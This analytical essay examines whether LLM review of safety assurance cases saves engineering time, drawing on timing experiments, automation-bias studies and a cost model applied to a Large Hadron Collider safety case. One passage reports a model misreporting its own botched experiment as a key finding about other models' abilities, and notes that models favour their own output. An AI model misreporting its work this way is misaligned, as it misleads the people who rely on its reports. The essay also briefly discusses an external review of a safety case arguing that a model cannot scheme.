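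Researchers can measure how long hazard analysis takes. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) had 21 students at the University of Stuttgart identify software safety requirements using STPA and two older methods, fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis. STPA was the most effective but took the longest, while the two older methods took about the same time. Judged on time alone, STPA would have looked like the worst choice. A similar experiment could compare engineers working with and without an LLM. Results from students might not hold for experienced safety engineers, which the researchers acknowledge in planning further work with experts.

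### Why software is easier to time, and still difficult

Code review is an obvious place to look for measurements. One programmer proposes a change to a program, and another reads it, comments and decides whether to accept it. LLMs can now write such comments too. The platforms programmers use automatically record when each change was opened and closed, while assurance projects rarely have such detailed records.

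But that record shows elapsed time, which is as poor a guide to effort here as in an assurance project. A change submitted on Friday afternoon and approved on Monday morning was open for almost three days, even if the reviewer spent ten minutes on it. A question in an LLM's review could even lengthen the elapsed time without adding much work, if the author takes a day to get around to it.

*Echoes of AI* (2025), a controlled experiment on AI assistants and the maintainability of code, had a similar problem. The researchers had planned to use the times at which 151 participants submitted their work, but 73 of them (48%) reported that they hadn't finished the task in one sitting, which made the recorded times highly unreliable. The researchers replaced some of the recorded times with 67 estimates that participants gave from memory, to the nearest half hour. They also removed 11 values of more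 than 16 hours as unreasonable.

Engineers reviewing an assurance case would be interrupted at least as often, since they wait for documents and for answers from domain experts. A study that estimated working time from comment dates would mostly measure this waiting.

### Developers who felt faster and were slower

People's impressions of their own speed can be badly wrong. In early 2025, METR, which evaluates AI systems, ran a randomised trial with experienced open-source developers. According to the abstract, quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, sixteen developers completed 246 tasks on mature projects where they had worked for five years on average. METR randomly assigned each task to allow or forbid AI tools. When developers could use AI, they mostly used Cursor Pro, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

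Developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Yet they believed it had made them 20% faster, according to Dubach (2026), a technology blogger. At those rates, a task that would take 100 minutes without AI would take roughly 119 minutes with it, but the developers would think it had taken roughly 80.

METR (2026) has since published results from a second trial, which began in August 2025 with newer tools. Ten of the original developers and 47 new ones submitted more than 800 tasks. The table gives the estimated change in working time when AI was allowed, with the range that METR considers plausible.

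| Trial and participants | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---:|---:|
| Early 2025, original developers | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| From August 2025, new developers | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both later intervals include zero, so neither result rules out that AI made no difference. METR still thinks it likely that developers in early 2026 gained more from AI than they had a year before. It also thinks the new estimates are likely too low, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those surveyed said they had held back certain tasks in case METR assigned them to work without AI. One developer said they avoided tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

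Leaving out a few such tasks can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine tasks that take four hours each with or without AI, and a tenth that takes 20 hours without AI but two with it. All ten tasks take 56 hours without AI and 38 with it, a saving of 32%. If the developer keeps the tenth task out of the trial, the measured saving is zero.

METR found other problems that would also affect a study of assurance work. Some developers worked on one task while an AI agent worked on another, which made it hard to report how long each took. An engineer who answers email while a model reviews a case has the same difficulty. Some developers also said that the quality of their finished work differed depending on whether they had used AI, for instance in how many tests or how much documentation they wrote. Comparing only the times would miss these differences.

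### What carries over to assurance work

The size and direction of METR's results do not carry over to LLM review of assurance cases. The developers mainly used AI to produce code, while an LLM reviewer criticizes the case without changing it. Programmers can also check code quickly by running tests, but no test can show within seconds whether a doubt about a beam loss monitor is justified. An LLM's mistakes are therefore slower to detect in assurance work, so checking could take a larger share of the time than it does in programming.

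On the other hand, a mistaken review finding enters the case only if an engineer accepts it, whereas a developer who accepts faulty code may spend hours tracing the fault. AI could slow down programmers and speed up reviewers, or the reverse.

The gap between belief and measurement is more likely to carry over, because it is about how people judge their own time. The developers had just finished the tasks and knew the projects well, but they still got the direction of the effect wrong. The nuclear analysts at Idaho had a harder job because they were predicting a saving on work they had not done, so their 50% estimate could be too high or too low. Engineers could also be wrong when they call an LLM's findings easy to review.

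Random assignment would need to be adapted because a safety team typically works on one case for months, while METR had hundreds of separate tasks. Researchers could randomly choose some branches of the argument for LLM review and leave the others to people alone. But the branches wouldn't be fully independent. If the model raised a doubt about the beam interlock, an engineer might look for the same weakness in the dumping system, and the branch without AI would benefit from the model's review.

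### Current models and a professional standard

Most of these studies used models that are now well out of date. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, has been testing current models on tasks from its own staff's jobs and grading the results as it would grade an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes the October 2026 round, in which the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average.

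Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, repeated the exercise in November with six models, including newer versions of both. None met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, although they score about the same on Epoch's index of benchmark results. A high benchmark score is therefore a poor guide to how much correction a model's work will need.

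A score of 65% doesn't mean that a model saves 65% of the time. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may have met the easier requirements and left the hard ones, and that a person still has to evaluate the work and fix each mistake. In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Someone reading only the write-up could easily have believed this, and a person had to check the experiment's setup to catch the error.

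The same could happen in a review. A model might fail to open the file that contains the evidence for a claim, then report that the case has no evidence for it. The finding would look like any other until an engineer looked for the file.

Hong found that models doing research tasks did poorly at picking out the most important findings. A reviewer needs this skill to keep a serious doubt from getting lost in a long list. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people, so a team that used the same model to draft a case and then review it might get an overly favourable review.

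A model whose work falls below an employee's standard could still save time. In LLM review assistance, the model doesn't have to do the whole job, and a list that contains one serious doubt may be worth having even if the rest falls well below a senior engineer's standard. Epoch also found one task, making basic charts, where Claude Fable 5.1's first attempt was acceptable most of the time, so Epoch removed that task from the test and now partly automates it. The models generally did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. This suggests that, in a safety case, they would be better at checking labels, references and consistency than at trying to defeat the argument.

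Epoch measured the quality of the work, not how long people needed to correct it, so its results can't be converted into person-days. They do show that current models still need supervision.

### Estimated and measured savings

The nuclear figures are either estimates, which compare observed work with imagined work, or comparisons of a tool's running time with a team's usual schedule. Measuring a time saving requires people to work both with and without the tool, or two similar groups to each work one way. METR's figures are measurements of this kind, though the absence of some people and tasks from the trial distorts the later ones.

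Estimates of working time can be wrong because small jobs are easy to forget. An engineer may remember that the model produced a good list in five minutes but forget the half hour spent preparing the documents, the first run that failed, or the conversation with a colleague about a finding that turned out to be wrong. Estimates for manual review may also be unreliable, since people may remember the last big review as painful and overestimate how long it took. Nobody has established which error is larger in assurance work.

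Misjudging whether an LLM saves time could have significant consequences even for a modest review. On the higher estimate, reviewing the Large Hadron Collider case took 18.5 person-days. An LLM that made the review 20% quicker would reduce that to 14.8 days, while one that made it 19% slower would increase it to 22.0. A team that misjudged its speed as badly as the developers in METR's study would believe it had saved almost four days when it had lost three and a half. There is no evidence on whether safety engineers would make an error of that size.

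A direct trial would be feasible. METR is considering experiments in which everyone does the same fixed task, and that design would suit assurance cases well. Researchers could plant known flaws in two cases of similar difficulty and ask 20 engineers to review both, one with an LLM and one without, in random order. They would record active working time, the flaws each engineer found and the time spent on findings that turned out to be wrong. The planted flaws would let them check whether faster reviews were also less thorough. At one day per case, the reviews would take 40 person-days, which is about twice the higher estimate for reviewing the collider case but less than half of the 91.9 person-days that the team recorded for the whole case.

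Even without running a trial, a company could ask engineers on its own projects to log the minutes they spend on each finding, including the ones they reject, and on preparing material for the model. At the end, it could ask them to guess the total before showing them the log. This would show how long triage takes and give some idea of how far to trust the engineers' estimates, but it wouldn't show how long the review would have taken without a model.

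## Can time saved in review return as a cost later?

When an LLM saves engineers time in review, they can miss flaws they have stopped looking for, or leave extra work for the independent assessor who reads the case next. Most of the evidence comes from code review, because no published study appears to have followed an assurance case from an LLM review to a regulator's decision. In their NASA review, Graydon and Lehman also question whether an LLM can save much time at all.

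### Thinking and typing

Of the 14 works that Graydon and Lehman surveyed, six gave cost as a reason for using LLMs, while 12 hoped for better results. On cost, Graydon and Lehman start from the premise that assurance cases are expensive because gathering data and thinking are difficult. They then ask, without claiming a finding, how much anyone can save "by automating away some typing" if a model can't do the engineers' thinking, and whether that saving is enough to justify any risk to safety.

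The Large Hadron Collider case supports the premise that typing takes little time. At an assumed 25 words per edit and 40 words a minute, typing all 2,543 edits would take about 26.5 hours. That is 3.3 of the 91.9 person-days, or less than 4%, and this estimate is probably too high because many edits were deletions or small changes.

A model probably saves more than typing, because drafting also involves finding the right passages in source documents and putting them in order. Graydon and Lehman count data gathering among the expensive parts of the work, and a model can do some of it. The nuclear analysts at Idaho estimated that a model's draft could halve the time needed to write a safety analysis. That would be impossible if the model replaced only a few percent of the work, though their estimate may be much too high.

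In review, the model saves hardly any typing, because a defeater is only a sentence or two long. It saves engineers some of the work of searching for doubts, but adds the work of judging whether each doubt it raises is right.

Whether that exchange saves time depends on how hard the doubt was to find. Any engineer can think of a power failure in seconds, so a model that suggests one saves almost no time. A doubt the team might never have found alone is worth much more, but it improves the case without saving any time. The model is most likely to save time on doubts that people would have found only after a long search.

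Graydon and Lehman also point out that supervising a model is a different task from doing the work, and that nobody knows how well people supervise models. They worry that automation could make the necessary thinking harder to do properly and easier to skimp on.

### Effort that builds understanding

Bloomfield distinguishes two kinds of struggle with assurance cases. In Type 1 struggle, people produce a good case because the effort taught them how the system works. In Type 2 struggle, they produce a good case despite the effort, which contributed only to the document. An engineer who works out why the collider treats a lost signal as a request to dump the beam is learning about the machine, while one who spends an afternoon renumbering goals probably isn't.

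Removing Type 2 struggle is a real saving, but a team that skips Type 1 struggle ends up knowing less. Bloomfield links this to a principle of UK nuclear regulation and treats the safety case as a way to show understanding. A company that sees the case only as a document to deliver will choose different tasks to automate.

In Bloomfield's experiment, Gemini Pro rewrote 285 claims from real safety cases as short logical statements, so that software could reason about them, and then turned the statements back into English. The meaning survived in 249 claims (87%) and changed or disappeared in the other 36. For example, a claim about "internal and external non-nominal conditions" lost the words "internal and external", so a reader of the new version wouldn't know that the original covered both.

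Formalising a claim could also help engineers understand it, because a claim that is hard to formalise may be too complicated or missing something. Bloomfield also suggests that discussing defeaters with a model can build understanding. Refining a prompt makes the engineer clarify the question, and using two models provides a second opinion. But he also lists risks, including reduced scrutiny and the temptation to cut corners when validating the output. Because models are articulate and persuasive, an engineer is more likely to accept an explanation without working through it.

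It is hard to separate the two kinds of effort in advance. Bloomfield notes that editorial issues can lead to "Eureka moments". In the painkiller pump case, an engineer fixing the duplicate label on the two goals marked G3 might notice that one of them has no support. If a program had fixed the labels, nobody would have needed to look at the goals. Even dull work can therefore have some value that a timesheet leaves out, though this isn't a good reason to keep renumbering goals by hand.

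Lost understanding could become expensive when the system changes, because someone then has to work out which parts of the case the change affects. Viger points out that a small change to a system may have effects all over its assurance case. An engineer who knows the argument well can find these effects faster than one who has to relearn it. LLMs may help here too, but in preliminary tests Viger and colleagues found them effective only for highly constrained updates, such as typographical changes, and were still evaluating wider ones.

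### False doubt and false confidence

Viger defends LLM review on the ground that a mistaken criticism creates false doubt, which wastes time, whereas a mistaken argument creates false confidence, which compromises safety. The resulting costs also arise at different times. A team deals with false doubts during triage, where it can count the hours spent and stop using the model if there are too many. False confidence may add no cost until there is an accident or a late redesign. A reviewing model's errors are therefore easier to manage than a drafting model's, even if they are more frequent. False doubt can still do some harm, because time spent on it comes out of the same budget as other safety work.

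A model's list of criticisms can create false confidence even if every criticism is correct. If the model reviews 50 claims and criticises six, it hasn't shown that the other 44 are sound. An engineer with a deadline may treat those 44 as checked and miss a serious flaw in one of them.

*Viewpoint on the Consequences and Mitigation of Cognitive Bias*, an article on AI in breast imaging, describes a similar problem in radiology. In its hypothetical example, an AI system flags a lesion that an earlier scan had already reported. Satisfied that they have found the main problem, the radiologist stops searching and misses a suspicious cluster in the other breast. The article also suggests that AI could reduce this bias by providing an independent second reading, so it may matter a great deal whether the person or the AI reads the image first.

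### Do people search less once they have seen a model's list?

The most relevant experiment found that they probably do. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues, 2024), 29 developers did 72 reviews of small programs in which the researchers had planted flaws. Each developer was supposed to do one review with no help, one starting from a review by GPT-4, and one starting from a list of every planted flaw. The researchers wrote the list themselves but told the developers it was automatically generated, to simulate a much better tool.

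| Result | No help | GPT-4 review | Complete list |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Issues reported (mean) | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Planted flaws reported (typical review) | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Different lines commented on, all reviewers | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Total time (mean, minutes) | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Confidence in own review (mean, 1 to 5) | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews contained 42% of the planted flaws on average, and the developers who started from them reported 50%, so they added very few. If they had searched as well as the unaided developers, who found 50%, and had been equally likely to find a flaw whether or not GPT-4 had found it, they would have reported about 71% (0.42 + 0.58 × 0.50).

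Some of that gap may have another cause. If GPT-4 found only easy flaws that people would have found anyway, the total would have stayed at 50% even with a full search. The lines that people commented on are better evidence of a narrower search. Unaided developers commented on 484 different lines in total, compared with 371 for those who started from GPT-4's reviews. Tufano and colleagues found that the second group mostly stayed on the places the model had flagged.

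The developers who had GPT-4's help reported more issues, but the additional ones were mostly minor. Two outside developers rated severity from 1 to 3, and gave the planted flaws an average of 2.2 and GPT-4's additional issues 1.6. Confidence hardly changed with GPT-4's help, which suggests that people can narrow their search without feeling more certain of the result. If so, asking engineers how confident they are would be a poor way to detect a narrowed search.

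Even with a list that contained every planted flaw, the developers saved no time, because they still had to read the comments and check them against the code. The differences in time were not statistically significant, and the researchers had to discard 13 of the 72 timings, so the experiment doesn't show that assistance made reviews slower. It does suggest that a more accurate model won't save much time by itself if people keep checking everything it reports. If they stop checking, they may save time, but with a greater risk of error.

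GPT-4 is an old model, and a program of a few hundred lines is much easier to read than a safety case. Current models would find more of the planted flaws. That could make the narrowing less harmful, because fewer flaws would remain, or it could make people trust the list more and search even less.

Reviewers' habits can also change over months of use. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) studied people who review code written by AI agents. Between the first and last tenth of their reviews, average comments on specific lines fell from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, while approvals rose. Reviewers whose approval rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those with stable approval rates wrote about as many as before. This pattern fits a decline in inspection, but the agents' code may also have improved, or the reviewers may have learned which problems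 to ignore.

Safety engineers triaging a model's findings might develop the opposite habit from code reviewers, who risk approving changes too easily. Since most findings turn out not to be worth acting on, an engineer who has rejected 30 in a row may reject the next one too quickly.

Researchers could track what reviewers look at, which would measure their search more directly than counting comments does. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of radiologists reading chest X-rays, recorded how marks from computer-aided detection changed reading time and how much of the lungs they looked at. For an assurance case, the editing software could log which nodes each reviewer opened, with and without a list from the model.

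### How much searching can a team give up?

*The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) models this problem mathematically for safety analysis. The "shadow" is whatever engineers fail to consider because an AI's analysis has narrowed their thinking. In the model, it has four causes: the AI's categories limit the problems people imagine, checking its output leaves less time to explore, people doubt hazards the AI didn't list, and managers shorten the schedule because the AI is fast.

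In Siddique's example, an engineer working alone finds 85% of the safety issues and the AI alone finds 65%. If the AI goes first, the engineer has a reduced chance of finding each issue that it missed. Siddique multiplies assumed factors of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.7 for the effects on the engineer's thinking, and 0.6 for the shorter schedule:

0.65 + 0.35 × (0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7) × 0.6 × 0.85 ≈ 0.68

So the engineer and the AI together find 68%, which is worse than the engineer alone. If the engineer goes first, the AI has a chance to add some of the remaining 15%. Siddique assumes that seeing the engineer's analysis reduces the AI's ability to find new issues by 30%, and that the engineer accepts 70% of its new findings:

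0.85 + 0.15 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65 ≈ 0.90

Siddique presents these numbers as illustrative, and nobody has measured them in safety work. The conclusion that the engineer should review first agrees with the advice of Tufano and colleagues and with the practitioners in Viger's study who found the tool most useful after their own first pass.

But the second formula leaves out something that matters for cost. Siddique says that a shorter schedule also affects the engineer's first pass, yet the formula uses the full 85%. If *t* is the share of the original time that the engineer keeps, then applying Siddique's own rule for time pressure gives:

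0.85*t* + (1 − 0.85*t*) × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.65

At *t* = 0.6, the shorter schedule in the first example, the result is about 67%, slightly worse than letting the AI go first. It equals the engineer's original 85% at *t* ≈ 0.92, so in this model a team can cut its own searching by only about 8% before the analysis becomes worse than it was without AI. If reviewing the collider case takes 18.5 person-days, the higher estimate, that cut would save about 1.5 person-days, which triage could easily use up.

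The true limit on the cut is probably higher. The rule assumes that reviewers with a tenth less time find a tenth fewer issues, but they probably find fewer issues in the last hours of a review than in the first. A model that found more than 65% of the issues would also allow a larger cut. Still, the calculation shows why "human first" is not enough to protect quality if a manager shortens the human review to pay for the tool.

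### Who does the extra work?

Evidence that AI moves work to other people also comes from software. In February 2025, GitHub, the largest open-source software platform, introduced Copilot Reviewer, which comments on proposed changes to a program. The people who decide whether to accept such changes are called maintainers. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (Xu, Medappa and Tunc, 2026) compared 689 maintainers who began using the tool with 1,902 who did not. Those who used it handled about 14% more comments per change and 10% more changes.

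The increase in changes is unlikely to carry over to assurance cases. Contributors to open-source projects can submit a change whenever they like, but a company doesn't submit more safety cases just because feedback is quicker. Even in the open-source projects, submissions by people rose sharply in the first month and then fell below those in the comparison group, while submissions from automated accounts kept rising. The increase in comments is more relevant because somebody has to read them, although part of that increase may be automatic if the count includes Copilot's own comments.

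When output grows but review capacity stays fixed, the share of work that people review can fall. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed a company where AI had sped up coding. The share of changes reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The study found no sudden drop in quality. A safety regulator has much less freedom to accept cases that no person has read, so longer or more numerous submissions would probably create a queue instead.

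LLM review could make submissions longer even if people write every word. If developers accepted a quarter of the 97 collider findings, they would add about 24 defeaters to the case. If each defeater needs three nodes (for the doubt, the answer and the evidence), the case grows by 72 nodes, or 14%. The extra nodes may improve the case, but the assessor has to read them.

The developer must also decide whether to show the assessor the findings it rejected. An experiment at Meta suggests that doing so would take up the assessor's time. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), an AI turned reviewers' comments into suggested code, and reviews took longer when reviewers could see the suggestions. The reviewers felt responsible for checking the AI's work as well as the author's. The delay disappeared when Meta showed the suggestions to authors and collapsed them for reviewers.

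If the developer hides rejected findings from a safety assessor, the assessor has no record of any serious doubt that was wrongly dismissed. Hiding rejected findings didn't have this disadvantage at Meta. A reasonable compromise would be for the developer to give the assessor a short list of the serious doubts it dismissed and why, with the complete log available on request.

An assessor may also need to investigate how the developer used the AI. Siddique points out that two hazard tables can look identical even when one reflects thorough human work and the other is AI output that people accepted without looking for other hazards. He proposes that assessors ask who analysed what, in which order, and how capable the AI was on comparable tasks. Answering these questions would be new work for both developer and assessor, and Bloomfield asks whether inspectors have enough time to do a credible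 job even now.

None of this would appear on the developer's timesheet, so a company could honestly report a saving while the total effort rose. A regulator that charges for its time would bill the company for some of the extra work.

### What regulators have said

Regulators so far seem mainly interested in automated drafting. The US Federal Aviation Administration's roadmap for AI safety assurance, which Graydon and Lehman quote, says that documentation for existing certification processes "can also be auto generated". This would shorten the developer's work, but the quoted statement doesn't cover the time an official would need to check the result.

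*AI & Nuclear Regulation* (2025), a post by the anti-nuclear campaign group CND Salisbury, summarises a New Civil Engineer story reporting that the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), Britain's nuclear safety regulator, was examining "AI-enhanced drafting" of safety assessments in September 2025 as part of a review of its assessment principles. *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for ONR by the consultancy Adelard, mentions generating safety cases as a possible use of AI in the industry. But the trial that ONR (2026) reported in May covered two systems for analysing images and video, so it provides no evidence about AI-assisted documents.

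A strategy document from the Nuclear Institute, a professional body, calls for guidance on using generative AI for "safety case support", and for a joint group of companies and regulators to refine it. Until such guidance exists, a developer can't be sure what an assessor will ask about a model's role in a review. The developer could easily record the model, the documents it received and the order of work during the review, but reconstructing them a year later would be much harder.

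### Flaws found before submission

LLM review can also reduce later work. When an assessor finds a flaw, they write a question, the developer investigates and replies, and the assessor reads the reply and perhaps a revised case. If the developer finds the flaw first, most of that correspondence is unnecessary.

In the collider case, for example, a model could take seconds to flag the possible mismatch over the beam interlock's 100-microsecond limit, and an author could settle it by asking CERN. In a formal assessment, the same question could take weeks to resolve, even if each person spent only an hour on it. Catching it early saves much more if the design is actually too slow, because changing a design on paper costs far less than replacing installed hardware.

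Data from GitHub provide some evidence that early findings speed up acceptance. Xu and colleagues found that maintainers accepted changes written by people slightly faster when Copilot had reviewed them. At any given moment, the rate of acceptance was about 4% higher than for changes without a Copilot review. For changes from automated accounts, the rate was about 21% lower. The benefit also shrank as changes got larger, which is discouraging for a document as large as a safety case. Copilot did not review a random selection of changes, so the selection may explain some of these differences.

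An early review helps only if it finds flaws that the assessor would have raised or that would have caused trouble later. Correcting 50 small ambiguities that no assessor would have mentioned may not prevent a single question. If the developer has cut back its own search for flaws, the assessor may find some that the old review would have caught, which adds rounds of questions.

Early LLM review is more worthwhile if assessors also begin to use LLMs. The developer would then have to answer many of the same LLM-generated objections anyway, including the mistaken ones, and doing so before submission would be cheaper. But if the developer and assessor used the same model, they would also tend to miss the same flaws, and the assessor's review would be less independent than it appeared.

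## Under what conditions does LLM review save more than it costs?

LLM review saves effort when running the model and dealing with its findings takes less time than the human work it replaces plus any later rework it prevents. For the Large Hadron Collider case, the saving would be just a day or two if the model replaced only the team's booked review time, and it would disappear if engineers needed more than about 22 minutes per finding. A larger saving would have to come from holding fewer joint sessions or catching a design flaw before it became expensive to fix.

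### A simple cost formula

net change in effort = *S* + (*N* × *t*) + *R* − *D* − *W*

All the amounts of work are in person-days, and a negative result is a saving.

- *S* is set-up and running: collecting documents, writing prompts and running the model, including failed runs.
- *N* is the number of findings, and *t* is the average triage time per finding, including the findings engineers reject.
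- *R* is extra resolution work, the time spent fixing flaws that nobody would otherwise have dealt with.
- *D* is displaced human review, the reviewing that people can drop without missing more serious flaws.
- *W* is later rework avoided, the extra time that fixing the same flaws later would have taken.

The fee for the model itself hardly matters. At $1,500 per person-day, a $50 run would cost the same as about 16 minutes of an engineer's time.

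How a repair counts depends on what would have happened without the model. Suppose the model finds a missing link that takes an hour to add. If a colleague would have noticed the gap the following week, the team would have spent that hour anyway, so it doesn't affect the comparison. If an independent assessor would have noticed it months later, when resolving it would have taken six hours, the team saves five hours, which count under *W*. The hour is extra work, counted under *R*, only if nobody would ever have dealt with the gap, and a comparison at equal quality should report that hour separately.

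### The collider example

The table lists the inputs, with the effort figures taken from the team's timesheet.

| Input | Value | Status |
|---|---:|---|
| Total effort on the case | 91.9 person-days | Measured |
| Booked review | 4.5 person-days | Measured |
| Findings on the collider case | 97 | Measured |
| Acceptance rate | 25% | Measured, for the collider and cruise control together |
| Triage time per finding | 15 minutes | Assumed |
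| Share of booked review displaced | 100% or 50% | Assumed |
| Set-up, extra resolution, rework avoided | 0 | Assumed, to keep the example simple |

Triaging 97 findings at 15 minutes each takes about 24 hours, or 3.0 person-days. At the 25% acceptance rate from Viger's conference paper, engineers would read four findings for each one they kept, so each accepted finding would take an hour of triage. The team would save about 1.5 days if the model replaced all 4.5 days of booked review, but would lose about 0.8 days if it replaced half.

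The break-even triage time, in minutes per finding, is 480 × *D* / *N*, since a person-day has 480 minutes. That is about 22 minutes if the model replaces all the booked review and 11 minutes if it replaces half. One day of set-up would lower the 22-minute figure to about 17 minutes.

The 15 minutes is a guess, and the average may be very different from the time a typical finding takes. Suppose engineers settle 90 of the findings in five minutes each, but the other seven take three hours each because someone has to consult CERN. The total is 28.5 hours, about three-quarters of it spent on the seven slow findings, and the average is almost 18 minutes. An engineer who remembered the work as "about five minutes each" would put the total at only about eight hours.

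The example also assumes that one person triages each finding. If two people read every finding and discuss their disagreements, triage could take 2.4 times as long, or 7.3 days. LLM review would then save nothing overall, even if it replaced all the booked review.

### The 97 findings did not cover the whole case

The example also favors the model because it counts triage for only part of the case but assumes the model replaces review of all of it. According to Rohlinger and colleagues, the findings on the collider and the cruise control together covered nine fragments of the two arguments. That is about 19 findings per fragment, so the collider's 97 findings would correspond to roughly five fragments.

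A fair calculation requires the number of findings for all 506 nodes, which depends on how much of the case the fragments contained. If they contained half of it, a full review at the same rate would produce 194 findings, and the break-even triage time would fall to 11 minutes per finding, even if the LLM replaced all the booked review. If they contained a tenth, there would be 970 findings. Triage at 15 minutes each would take 30 person-days, and the break-even time would be just over two minutes, barely enough to read a finding and locate the claim it refers to.

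A team could ask the model for fewer findings. The researchers prompted GPT-4 in three ways: with background information, with generic doubts and with challenges specific to the context. Using only one of these might cut the 970 findings to about 320, if each produced a third of them. Triage would still take 10 days, more than twice the time booked for the review. Triage would take far less time if the team asked for only the ten most serious findings, but current models are not good at choosing the most important ones.

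### The ceiling on savings

Even if LLM review replaced all the booked review and triage took no time, the collider team's total effort would fall by only about 5%. With 3.0 days of triage, it would fall by 1.6%. Using the higher estimate of review time, 18.5 days including the joint sessions, the maximum reduction is about 20%.

These limits make some commercial claims look implausible if the LLM only reviews the safety case. Siddique reports that some vendors and consultancies promise to cut certification effort by 60% to 80% with AI-powered safety analysis. To save that much, the AI would have to take over much of the analysis, writing and evidence gathering.

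LLM review can save even fewer days on a small case. Viger and colleagues mention seven earlier industrial cases built with eliminative argumentation, which ranged from 14 to 513 nodes and included a rail case with 40. At the collider team's pace of 5.5 nodes a day, a 40-node case would take about seven days, and review, at 5% of that time, would take less than three hours. If preparing documents for the model took half a day, it would take longer than the entire review.

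Independent review can take much longer, which leaves more time to save. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) reports that six people each spent about one day a week for three months reviewing a single published argument. Google DeepMind had argued that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model lacks the ability to cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals its developers didn't intend. The review took about 78 person-days, roughly 17 times the review time booked for the collider. Triaging 97 findings at 15 minutes each would take less than 4% of those 78 days.

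A model could probably have helped with some of the work. DeepMind argued in part that an AI would need the stealth of the most skilled humans to cause severe harm. The reviewers looked for counterexamples and found the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, when one faulty update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems without any stealth. A current model can suggest well-known incidents like this in seconds, and a reviewer can check them almost as quickly.

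But much of the reviewers' difficulty came from missing information. The published case didn't define "severe harm" or make clear whether "internal deployment" meant a few research teams or all of Google, so the reviewers had to choose their own definition and reason about both possibilities. A model with the same documents would face the same gaps. The reviewers also spent some of the 78 days learning the review method, which they wouldn't have to do again for their next case.

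### What would change the result

The table shows how the collider example changes under different assumptions. Unless stated otherwise, it uses the same 97 findings and 15 minutes of triage. It still excludes set-up and extra resolution work.

| Scenario | Triage (days) | Work saved (days) | Net change (days) |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| All booked review displaced | 3.0 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Half of booked review displaced | 3.0 | 2.25 | +0.8 |
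| Half of booked review displaced, acceptance doubled by a shorter list | 1.5 | 2.25 | −0.7 |
| All booked review and one joint session a week displaced | 3.0 | 11.5 | −8.5 |
| All booked review and all joint sessions displaced | 3.0 | 18.5 | −15.5 |
| No review displaced, one 60-day redesign avoided | 3.0 | 60.0 | −57.0 |

Joint sessions matter so much because each one occupied four people for two hours. Cancelling one of the two weekly sessions for seven weeks would save seven person-days, more than all the booked review. (Without the probable double counting in the 18.5-day figure, the largest saving in the table's session scenarios is 12 days instead of 15.5.)

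However, the model might make those sessions longer by giving the team more defeaters to discuss. Viger and colleagues found that defeaters, especially unresolved ones, were the main subject of the discussions, and all six links the team added between branches of the argument were beneath a defeater. If four people spent five minutes on each of 24 accepted findings, that alone would take one person-day.

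Doubling the acceptance rate to 50% would halve the triage time per accepted finding, from an hour to 30 minutes, but total triage time would fall only if the model reported fewer findings. If it reported the same 24 useful findings in a list of 48, triage would take 1.5 fewer days. If it still reported 97 findings but 48 were useful, triage would take as long as before and the team would have twice as many doubts to resolve. The second outcome is better for safety but could make the case more expensive to produce.

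The time saved by avoiding a late redesign can outweigh everything else. The 60 days in the table is an invented figure, equal to three people working for a month, and the model won't prevent a redesign on most projects that use it. If triage takes 3.0 days and the model displaces no review, it breaks even on average when it has a 5% chance of preventing a 60-day redesign. If a full review produces 970 findings and takes 30 days to triage, the chance has to be 50%.

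A team that cuts its own search can lose this benefit. If the model adds five percentage points to the chance of catching such a flaw, but the shorter human review takes away five, the expected benefit is zero. The redesign would also come out of the engineering budget, not the safety team's, so a manager who looked only at the cost of the assurance case would miss this part of the return.

### Three ways to use the model

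When a team runs the model after a full human review, the model replaces almost none of the human work, so whether it saves more than it costs depends on how much triage it requires and how much rework it avoids. In the collider example, the team would spend three more days and get about 24 accepted doubts, some of which it might already have recorded. That makes the case more expensive to produce, but possibly better value. The team could instead give another engineer three more days to review the case, but no published study appears to have compared the two options.

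This order protects the human search, although engineers may still come to doubt a hazard that isn't on the AI's list. Siddique also describes a stricter version, in which the engineers and the AI work separately and a lead analyst merges the results. That removes the pressure to agree with the AI, but someone has to match up the duplicates.

Running the model before the human review is most likely to displace human work, but also most likely to lower quality. Siddique estimates that engineers who start from an AI's analysis spend 60% to 70% of their effort verifying it. In a ten-day review, that would leave only three or four days to find what the AI missed. Although this is not a measured figure, it shows how checking the AI's findings can take up most of a fixed review budget without anyone deciding to cut the search for other flaws. The main effects of this arrangement are displaced review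 work and missed flaws, but timesheets record only the displaced work.

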